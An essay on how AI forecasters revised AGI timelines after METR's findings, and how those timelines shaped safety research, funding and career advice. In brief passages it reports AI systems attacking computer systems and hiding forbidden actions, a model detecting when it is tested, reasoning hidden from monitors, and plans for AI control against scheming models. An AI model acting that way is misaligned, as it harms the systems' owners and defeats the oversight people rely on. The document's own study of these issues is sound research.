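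The published researchers, mostly outsiders to the safety community, are more useful here. The thirteen-year shift in their timelines appeared in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release. They had barely reacted to GPT-3, and the shift came once they could use a capable chatbot themselves.

Lifland's median reached 2038 by January 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suggests GPT-4 and perhaps "further digesting Ajeya's update", meaning Cotra's August 2022 revision. If her revision was still affecting him some 17 months later, that is the kind of delayed response to a prominent person that herding would produce. He attributes his next move, to 2035 in mid-2024, partly to the people around him.

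In the last months of 2024, OpenAI presented o1 and o3, models that had learned to reason at length before answering. Lifland moved his forecast from 2035 to 2032 in December, citing higher scores than he expected on METR's AI research tasks and an early version of the *AI 2027* timelines model. Kokotajlo pushed his back from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. He said that Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him with their argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real jobs, and that he had probably been receptive to it because companies were gaining less from making models bigger.

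After the same news, two colleagues moved their timelines in opposite directions, which simple herding would not explain. These moves brought them closer together. Their median forecasts were eleven years apart in January 2024 and three years apart in April 2025, after they had built a model together. Either persuasion or copying could have narrowed the gap.

The same result can also give people good reason to move their forecasts in different directions. When METR's data suggested in 2025 that task lengths were doubling every four months instead of seven, one forecaster said that people who gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance should lower it a little, those at 20–25% should stay put, and those at 10% or less should probably go up. The most bullish group had already been counting on growth at least that fast. Epoch AI points out that others have late dates because they doubt that benchmarks measure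 progress towards AGI. A high score gives them less reason to change their forecasts.

### The AI Futures Project moves later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, which publishes its reasons along with its dates, has the best-documented revisions. In this table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
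|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | The models published with *AI 2027* |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, METR's finding that AI slowed developers down, a conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*, early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The new model |
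| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The 2025 moves toward later timelines are hard to explain as herding. The group had just become famous for the scenario AI 2027, and its members moved their forecasts later even though each move produced headlines about experts postponing the end of the world. They then published a grading that showed events running behind their scenario.

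Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction on 2 April 2026 in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project had switched to METR's revised task set and added three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

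Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. In a rough calculation that assumes a steady doubling rate and counts a year as 2,000 working hours, Kokotajlo's two changes together bring the date forward by about 25 months. About three-quarters of that comes from the faster doubling, which METR had measured, and the rest from his impression of what one model could do. The group's full model is more complicated and moved his date by about a year and a half.

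The group also acknowledged deferring slightly to some researchers at AI companies whom its members respected. These researchers kept predicting that AI research would be automated even sooner than the group thought, though the group noted that many other researchers had longer timelines.

In August the dates moved slightly earlier again. Lifland and colleagues now had three ways to forecast the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. In a footnote, the forecasters conceded that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. They also specified that their dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, which they had previously left vague, so part of the change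 since April may come from a change of definition.

The three authors still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead had a median of January 2029. Their 90th percentiles were up to forty years apart even though they shared a model, an employer and most of their evidence, so they do not appear to have copied each other's uncertainty ranges.

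The probability rule needs a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2027. In January 2025 Kokotajlo gave this roughly even odds. By early 2026 he gave it at most 27%. In November 2026 he and his colleagues put it between 35% and 65%, assuming no slowdown. His estimate therefore fell substantially and then rose substantially, and the whole path looks much less like movement in one direction than a list of his recent medians would.

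### A forecast that lasted a month

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 went out of date unusually fast. On 14 January she predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised her estimate above that in case the recent, faster growth continued.

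Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In a February post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

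She may have overcorrected by reacting within days to one noisy measurement. By November, the best models could do about 40 hours' worth of work on METR's harder new tasks. That was well above her January median and at the top of her January range, but far short of 100 hours with a few weeks left in the year.

Cotra expected the trend to steepen because long projects are easier to divide among workers than short ones. A team can split a month-long project into parts, but five people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job. She suggested that many year-long projects may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage much larger projects by delegating to each other. She doubted this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

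The post also records some pressure from other forecasters towards a later date. In January, Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2026. Several forecasters, including some who generally expected AGI sooner than she did, told her this seemed a bit high. She went back to thinking 10% was about right because of a result from Opus 4.6.

Other forecasters also explained what they had got wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times as long, and therefore shifted towards expecting faster progress in 2026.

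### Two weeks in November

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The next day Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project followed on 10 November with a forecast whose authors all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish member, had given one only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

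Lifland and colleagues were plainly surprised by an acceleration that their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. It put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in February the group had estimated uplift at only about 17% of what it predicted for that point.

The group used several simple methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave a date between July and September 2027. Staff reports of their own speed-up pointed to mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated pointed to late 2027. The group also kept only the simulated histories from its existing model that matched METR's estimate, which gave February 2027. When it also required a smaller acceleration in May, the date moved later.

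A result this surprising should change a forecaster's mind, but it should also make her wonder whether the measurement is wrong. Suppose she gives a large acceleration a 4% chance, as the model did, and a study like METR's would find one 70% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. After the finding, she should still give the acceleration only about a 23% chance of being real. If she distrusts her model and starts from 20%, she should end at 64%. The case for such a large revision therefore depends largely on how wrong the old model was, and the group reached no firm conclusion about that.

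Tom Davidson, who built the successor to Cotra's 2020 model, updated more selectively in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He now thought AI would fully automate AI research much sooner than he had expected, but he moved only moderately towards expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI then keeps speeding up its own progress until it reaches superintelligence. An intelligence explosion requires better AI to do more research work, that work to produce more progress despite limited computing power, and that progress to produce better AI. The METR report greatly raised his confidence in the first step. It raised his confidence in the second much less, since computing shortages might appear only later. Someone just copying an alarmed colleague would be unlikely to divide the question up like this.

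Others changed their timelines too. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano said AI might take over within six to twelve months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on 19 November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

These quick revisions could be a response to the evidence, since a surprising result had just come out and most of the forecasters explained how it affected their views. But herding could also explain them, because many of the forecasters were reading each other. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her analysis. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who used a simple model of Davidson's, commented on her analysis before publishing their own. The revisions by Cotra, the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Sentinel probably all rest on the same partly redacted METR report,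 so they are not four independent confirmations.

Mowshowitz complained that the revisions were late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and he asked what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. His complaint follows from the probability rule, since a forecaster who could guess that the report would alarm her should have been alarmed already. The complaint is a little unfair, because people had good reason to discount the companies' accounts of their own progress until an outsider had checked them, and METR's own team had not expected the result.

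The clearest move back came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's report but had grown less comfortable with it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he wrote on 22 November that people were updating too quickly.

His strongest objection is that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual level, one of Greenblatt's models suggests that this alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

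He also doubted the reports of huge gains from AI assistance. His explainer had assumed that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. He then calculated that, if this were true, the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about this sort of trade, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

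Multiplying the two effects gives progress about 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI assistance is the smaller of the two. This is below METR's central estimate of about 2 times, but METR had said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3. Tadepalli expected the true effect of AI assistance to be somewhat larger than the OpenAI survey implied. Even so, a forecaster who followed his argument could accept METR's measurement and still move her date much less than the AI Futures Project did.

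Tadepalli called the pattern of revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". The charge doesn't fit the AI Futures Project's record over two years, since its members spent most of 2025 moving their timelines later. It is more plausible for the November revisions. OpenAI's survey and METR's finding that models did badly at tasks requiring judgement both came out within about two weeks of the report, and both were reasons to move timelines at least part of the way back. Google DeepMind's new models had also caught up with its rivals' public ones, which Tadepalli took as evidence that secret, self-improving models were not yet giving Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive lead. Tadepalli was the only forecaster described here who had moved back by early December, though the others had had only a few weeks to do so.

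### The sceptics of 2025

Two EA Forum essays from the spring of 2025 argued against AGI by 2030 and made claims specific enough to check. One opened by flatly predicting that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The other, by a cognitive scientist, argued that people were reading far too much into benchmark scores.

| Claim in 2025 | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
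|---|---|---|
| Models score below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles people find easy, so they lack general intelligence | Leading models solved most of the puzzles within about a year | The low scores didn't last |
| The best model scores 25% on newly written mathematics problems, and the others below 5% | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics | Contradicted |
| Progress is slow and may be slowing further | METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before | Contradicted |
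| Self-driving cars have made dismal progress | Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities | Contradicted |
| Language models have not significantly sped up any part of science | They have in mathematics and software, much less in the laboratory | Partly borne out |
| Success on benchmarks doesn't carry over to other kinds of work | Models still do badly on open-ended tasks that need judgement | Largely borne out |
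| AI has little effect on earnings, hours or productivity | It has had no large effect on growth or employment | Borne out so far |
| No AGI on 1 January 2030, and none imminent | | Open |

The sceptics did worst when they treated a low score as a lasting limit. A commenter had warned that benchmark scores often stay near zero for a while and then jump, and this is roughly what happened with ARC-AGI-2. The claim that models only match patterns they have seen before has also become much harder to defend, because models have produced proofs of open problems that nobody had written down before.

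They did better on the gap between test performance and real work. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist long doubtful about such measurements, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks in November 2026. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers using AI heavily but getting less help from it in the laboratory. Todd agrees that AI's economic effects have been small so far.

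The sceptics also cited experts and superforecasters, most of whom gave much later dates. Experts on the LEAP panel still expected AGI around 2050 when asked in 2026, but such forecasts are less convincing as evidence that AGI is far off. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that the superforecasters' estimates dated from 2022, before ChatGPT, and that the same people had been very wrong about computing power.

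One of the essays described the community as a group of people saying ever smaller numbers to each other, from ten years down to two. This was the plainest form of the herding charge, but Kokotajlo, who expected AGI in about three years when the essay appeared, expected it in about five when asked again nine months later. Replying to the other essay, a researcher whose work it criticised said short timelines looked less likely than they had six months or a year before, partly because GPT-4.5 had been disappointing. In 2025, at least, some people who took short timelines seriously moved their estimates later when AI progress was slower than expected.

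The sceptics' remaining argument applies directly to the 2027 forecasts. METR measured progress in AI research at one company, and Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often accept that AI will automate such research. They doubt that an AI that excels at improving AI will then quickly master fields where data is scarce and success is hard to judge. METR's November findings don't test whether this would happen, so they gave someone who doubted it in October no reason to change her mind about superintelligence, even if she now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher much sooner.

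## Effects on what researchers work on

Safety researchers have to choose projects while forecasters still disagree about what will happen in 2027. Their work can make an advanced AI system safer only if they finish it and the company building the system adopts it before the system arrives. Researchers who expect AGI soon therefore have a reason to prefer projects they can finish quickly.

### Finishing in time

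Suppose that at the start of 2027 a researcher sees a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2033, which were typical views in the 2026 summit survey. She is choosing between a two-year research agenda and a ten-year one, and she expects AI companies to take another year to adopt the results of either.

The survey supplies only two points on her curve, so she has to guess the rest. She spreads the first 25% evenly over the four years to 2030, at about 6% a year. From 2031 to 2033 the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived falls by a third, from 75% to 50%, and she assumes it keeps falling by a third every three years.

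The two-year agenda would be in use by the end of 2029, and she sees an 81% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. For the ten-year agenda, in use by the end of 2037, the chance is 29%. The longer agenda is the better choice only if its results would be at least 2.8 times as valuable as the shorter one's. This threshold depends on her guess about the yearly chance of arrival after 2033. If she halved that chance, the 29% would rise to 38%, and results 2.1 times as valuable would be enough.

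The same choice looked very different in 2020, when Cotra gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. On that forecast, a ten-year agenda begun in early 2021 and in use by the end of 2031 had a better than 85% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrived. It was therefore worth choosing over a two-year agenda if its results would be a fifth more valuable.

A researcher who treats her median of 2033 as a deadline would reject the ten-year agenda outright because it runs until 2037. Toby Ord argues against this in his case for broad timelines. He gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes about five years to have much effect would keep about 80% of its expected value. He had once thought it was too late to write another. He guessed that when someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years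 to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after considering them.

Ord added that the world will have changed more if transformative AI arrives later. By 2035, different companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may be angry about unemployment, so plans that closely fit today's companies and politicians would be less useful. He wanted governments to prepare more for an early arrival, but suspected that people already working on AI risk might be focusing too much on that possibility.

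### How much more effort counts if AGI is near

So far the calculation assumes that good research is equally valuable whenever AGI arrives. Many researchers think effort counts for more if AGI comes early, which they call leverage. Their reasons are that fewer people would be working on the problem, governments would have had little time to respond, and researchers already know which companies and methods are likely to matter.

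In a post on the EA Forum, Levin started from Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which will come after AI can automate its own research. Levin then multiplied each period's share by a guess at its leverage and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
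| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

If research can influence only later decisions, the two-year agenda would be ready for about 79% of the important decisions and the ten-year one for less than 40%. With the leverage weights, these figures fall to about 50% and less than 13%. The shorter agenda's advantage grows from about twofold to about fourfold, but it also loses much of its value because so much of the weight falls before 2029. The argument therefore favours work that helps within months.

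Levin adapted the multipliers from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and thought they might be totally wrong.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Taylor and MacAskill accept that the danger of an AI takeover is greater and more neglected in the 2027 world. But later dates give the people working on the problem more time to learn and gather resources. If the effective altruism movement kept growing at its past rate of 10–25% a year, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

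They also considered how much good it would do to prevent a takeover:

value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize control of the world. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of avoiding this and several other failures, then multiplied those chances to calculate the value of the future.

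| AI research fully automated by | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both rated the 2035 world highest. They thought very fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They also thought authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would have more influence by 2045. On these figures, cutting takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 world would do as much good as cutting it by one point in the 2035 world.

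They found it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would manage this. They thought funders should aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend billions well in a year or two and because funders might later be able to hire thousands of AI researchers. They also thought people working on other problems, such as preventing coups, should tentatively plan for 2045.

The figures are not very reliable. The two estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, and Taylor and MacAskill wrote that on another day they could easily have put 2027 highest. Their division of labour is more useful because it shows that a researcher and a funder who agree about the date may have good reason to prepare for different dates.

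An EA Forum commenter who expected early automation gave another defense of the focus on short timelines, arguing that such work usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival helps less if AGI comes early. A tool for monitoring models would probably remain useful, but a campaign built around the present government is less likely to.

### Interpretability turns to quicker results

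Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. In an essay, Amodei hoped they could succeed "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". He saw the shortage of time as a reason to hurry this work.

His company's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to understand models completely. For years it mainly aimed to break neural networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

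That window fits a forecast of 2027 or 2028 well, but Lindsey's first reasons concern existing models. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needed to find out why. The answer often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability researchers. Claude Mythos 5.2 was also much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who check only the written reasoning will miss more.

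Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) described it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team wanted to work directly on problems that matter for AGI and to measure its progress with experiments. It had already published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into separate concepts.

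Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had told the interviewer Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safety methods. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he gave Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. The model could often detect when it was being tested, and researchers can suppress that awareness by altering the model's internal activity, without understanding the whole model.

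Critics of the shift to pragmatic interpretability emphasize timelines more. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls ambitious interpretability work "a hard sell when safety pressure is high and timelines are short", but argues that the pragmatic alternative is broken in ways that are easy to miss. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought that scientists can rarely predict how a great breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

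Some researchers still pursue full understanding of neural networks. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. In one old image model, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, they could make sense of 99–100% of them, and Cammarata reports that most neurons in far larger models are now understandable too. If he is right, full understanding may take much less time than its former supporters assumed, and short timelines would be a weaker reason to give up on it.

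### Handing the research to AI

A ten-year research agenda could also finish early if AI did most of the work. If people spend three years on it from the start of 2027 and AI then does the remaining seven years' work at seven times the speed, it would finish at the end of 2030 instead of 2036.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, wrote that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027, and that existing plans were inadequate for such high stakes. He wanted other people to publish detailed plans, and offered his own. Its central aims included ensuring that the first AI to significantly speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, was not secretly scheming against its developers. Developers would try to keep models reasoning in words that people can read and trust, and would add monitoring and other restrictions,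 known as AI control, as a second line of defence.

In the comments under *What's the short timeline plan?*, one reader pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments would not react in time. The reader said a plan built around government would look very different, with more effort going into oversight, security and slowing the race between companies. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see somebody write one. Another commenter thought the plan said too little about how to align AI, since control may eventually fail.

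By February 2026, automated alignment research was one of the main subjects debated in summit attendees' memos. Some attendees treated it as a workable strategy, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. An AI able to do years of alignment research may itself be dangerous, so people would need a reason to trust its results before the research meant to provide that reason is complete.

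Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that the prospect of automated research is a reason to do slow theoretical work such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason. In Nesov's view, people could use even a hopelessly incomplete theory to direct future AI systems that do research. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising.

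One commenter who replied to Nesov agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from work on existing models or policy, and a mistaken theory might lead the AI astray. The commenter also suspected that theorists wanted a reason to continue. That may be so, but people who had already moved to faster projects had a similar motive to believe that theory was worthless.

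### What lost support

The LessWrong critic reports that funders turned down human intelligence enhancement because of short AI timelines. This is the most direct account of a cause losing support for that reason. Advocates of enhancement hope that more intelligent people could help humanity handle AI.

Short timelines do weaken the case for methods that start with embryos. A child born in 2028 would turn 20 in 2048, and the researcher in the earlier example gives only about a 7% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year. Methods that work on adults could help sooner. A 7% chance might also justify some spending on embryo methods if the benefits were large enough, so short timelines alone don't settle whether to fund them. The critic had a stake in the subject, and funders may have had other objections that they were less comfortable mentioning.

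MIRI's turn from private research to public advocacy was the largest change at any organisation described here. Campaigning to slow AI down makes sense if safety research needs more time than the world has. But MIRI had also become pessimistic about the research itself, which would have been a reason to change course even if AGI were decades away.

In the summit survey, respondents who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 or earlier leaned towards devoting more resources to the danger of misaligned AI taking over. Those with later dates leaned substantially towards devoting less, which brought the overall average slightly below zero, to −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Support was much stronger for work on people using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent dictatorship. 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for this, and the average was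 +0.78.

The split fits Taylor and MacAskill's reasoning that if AGI comes later, companies and governments have more time to solve misalignment, so extra money may do more good elsewhere. But respondents may also have interpreted the question in different ways. A commenter suggested that some had imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others had imagined a fixed budget and felt they had to cut something.

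Respondents also chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. This could be because respondents expected short timelines and thought research was too slow, or because they thought technical research already received enough resources.

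### How far the dates explain the changes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to quicker results during 2025, while Kokotajlo and Lifland were moving their median forecasts later. If shorter timelines were driving these changes, longer ones should have made researchers more patient. The two forecasters' medians were still only five to ten years away at the end of the year, so the team may have felt hurried anyway. But disappointing tools and a new supply of misbehaving models explain the timing of its shift better than any forecast does.

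Access to models has also changed what researchers can do. Researchers couldn't investigate why an AI agent had broken into a company's computers until such agents existed. The best places to do this work are usually the companies that own the models, because outsiders often can't inspect a model's internal activity. Researchers who join those companies will tend to work on the companies' current problems, whether or not they expect transformative AI by 2030.

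Hiring can therefore look like an effect of timelines when it has other causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was moving to help design Claude's character. He had joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019, on a team whose early hypotheses somebody summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Shorter timelines may have contributed to his move, but he could not have taken up this work in 2019 because Claude did not yet exist.

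Funders also affect research agendas, and their timelines may influence which projects researchers propose. A researcher who expects AGI in 2045 may still propose an 18-month project if she thinks her funder expects AGI in 2030. Short timelines would then have affected her choice even though she doesn't hold them herself.

The evidence that timelines influenced a choice is strongest where people gave them as a reason when making it, as the funders reportedly did with intelligence enhancement and Hobbhahn did with his plan. The evidence from the summit survey is weaker because it asked about dates and resources at the same time, and someone who already worked on misaligned AI might have both expected an early date and wanted more money for the field.

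### Work that suits any date

In April 2025 a leading campaigner for a pause in AI development argued on the EA Forum that people should stop adjusting their plans to every new forecast. In the campaigner's view, a good intervention should work across a wide range of timelines, and one that depends on small changes in them is probably too fragile. The campaigner had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. These people seemed to think work counted only if they completed it before their median date for transformative AI, although a project can do good every year it runs.

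The earlier example supports this for small changes. If every date in the researcher's forecast moves one year later, the ten-year agenda's results need to be about 2.6 times as valuable as the two-year agenda's, instead of 2.8 times. She should switch agendas only if her estimate of that ratio is between those two numbers. In 2020 the required ratio was below 1.2, so the much larger shift since then would reverse many more decisions.

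One person who replied agreed that people plan too much around a median forecast, but thought better forecasts would still be very useful. They said that evidence-based forecasts had persuaded people in government to pay attention to AI, and that forecasting models sometimes gave later dates than those people mentioned at AI companies and at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. The campaigner answered that forecasts invite quibbling about numbers and can frighten newcomers without helping them act.

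Another EA Forum commenter complained that some researchers pay too little attention to short timelines. Many study problems other than alignment, but the commenter had seen almost no research reports on how to solve those problems if AGI came soon. The commenter thought the best answer was to pause AI development.

A pause would be useful at almost any date before dangerous AI arrives, but campaigning for one also takes time. If the campaign took ten years to change the law and the law took another year to come into effect, the pause would have a 29% chance of being in time, the same as the ten-year research agenda.

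## Career and education advice based on short timelines

Leaving university or committing five years to a doctorate is a bigger bet on when AGI will arrive than choosing a research project, and it is harder to undo. A researcher can usually drop the wrong project within a year or two. Students facing these choices get much of their advice from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

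In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on the arrival of AGI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to cover others. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argues that AGI might come much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier, that people could still influence it before laws and norms were settled, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to help more of them do so. The organisation would keep its old articles online but write almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI, and it would be more selective about advertising jobs in other areas. It still didn't think that everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

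80,000 Hours had also compared the dates by which five groups of forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving. Three of the groups used Metaculus's definition of AGI, the researchers were asked about AI that beats people at every task, and the company leaders' definition was unclear.

| Group | 25% chance by | Reasons to listen | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 | They see the next models first, and had been the most accurate about recent progress | They gain from hype and had been too optimistic |
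| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | They know the technology, and self-selection is weaker | They aren't forecasters, and some answers were inconsistent or already wrong |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 | Good record on near-term events | They seem unusually interested in AI |
| 33 superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Good record on near-term events | They knew less about AI and answered before ChatGPT |
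| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Excellent record, and more knowledge of AI | Even more drawn to the subject |

The review gave every group's forecasts some weight, without calculating a weighted average, and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, though many experts expected a much longer wait. It relied more on its own analysis of what drives AI progress, and used the forecasts mainly to show that an early date was not a fringe opinion. The published researchers offered weaker support for this, with a median estimate of only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, although the same surveys had also predicted that AI would manage simple Python programming years later than it did.

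The review argues that a divided field should still worry people, because nobody should board an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, even if the other 70% disagree. This is a good argument for society to prepare, but a weaker one for a student deciding whether to give up a degree, since giving up a degree is a much bigger sacrifice than missing a flight.

Critics on the EA Forum were more concerned about what the community would lose. One wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work under another name and keep its general service, which had taken thirteen years to earn people's trust. The critic added that if AGI was five years away, the world also needed experts on nuclear war and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. Replying to the original announcement, a staff member accepted that the organisation might reach fewer of its traditional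 readers, but said that the website didn't convey the urgency the staff felt and that they wanted to be honest about it.

Until January 2026 the announcement referred to "AGI by 2030"; it now refers to AGI within the next decade. 80,000 Hours explains in a note that it puts more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on the years before 2030, and less than half on either period. Its strategy stayed the same. That is defensible for an organisation, since AI risk would deserve attention on either timeline, but the difference between AGI in 2029 and AGI in 2034 matters to a student choosing a five-year degree.

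The advice has become more varied. In May 2026 Todd published a new edition of the organisation's career book, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* describes as fully rewritten for AI. According to *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026), Todd sketches three futures, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone has to bet on the earliest. A senior official can do a great deal this year, while a new graduate may do more good later. He thinks people who want to move quickly can find a job in the field within months, and recommends that they take an introductory course, talk to many possible employers and produce one substantial piece of work to show them.

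### A PhD begun in 2027

The doctorate is the hardest of these choices because many people in the field expect AGI to arrive in about the time it takes to finish one. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* says a doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and recommends going straight to work if the main aim is to gain skills or credibility. It argues that employers in machine learning and AI safety care about good work and hardly at all about degrees. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* replies that the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead research, though it agrees that most jobs in the field don't require a doctorate.

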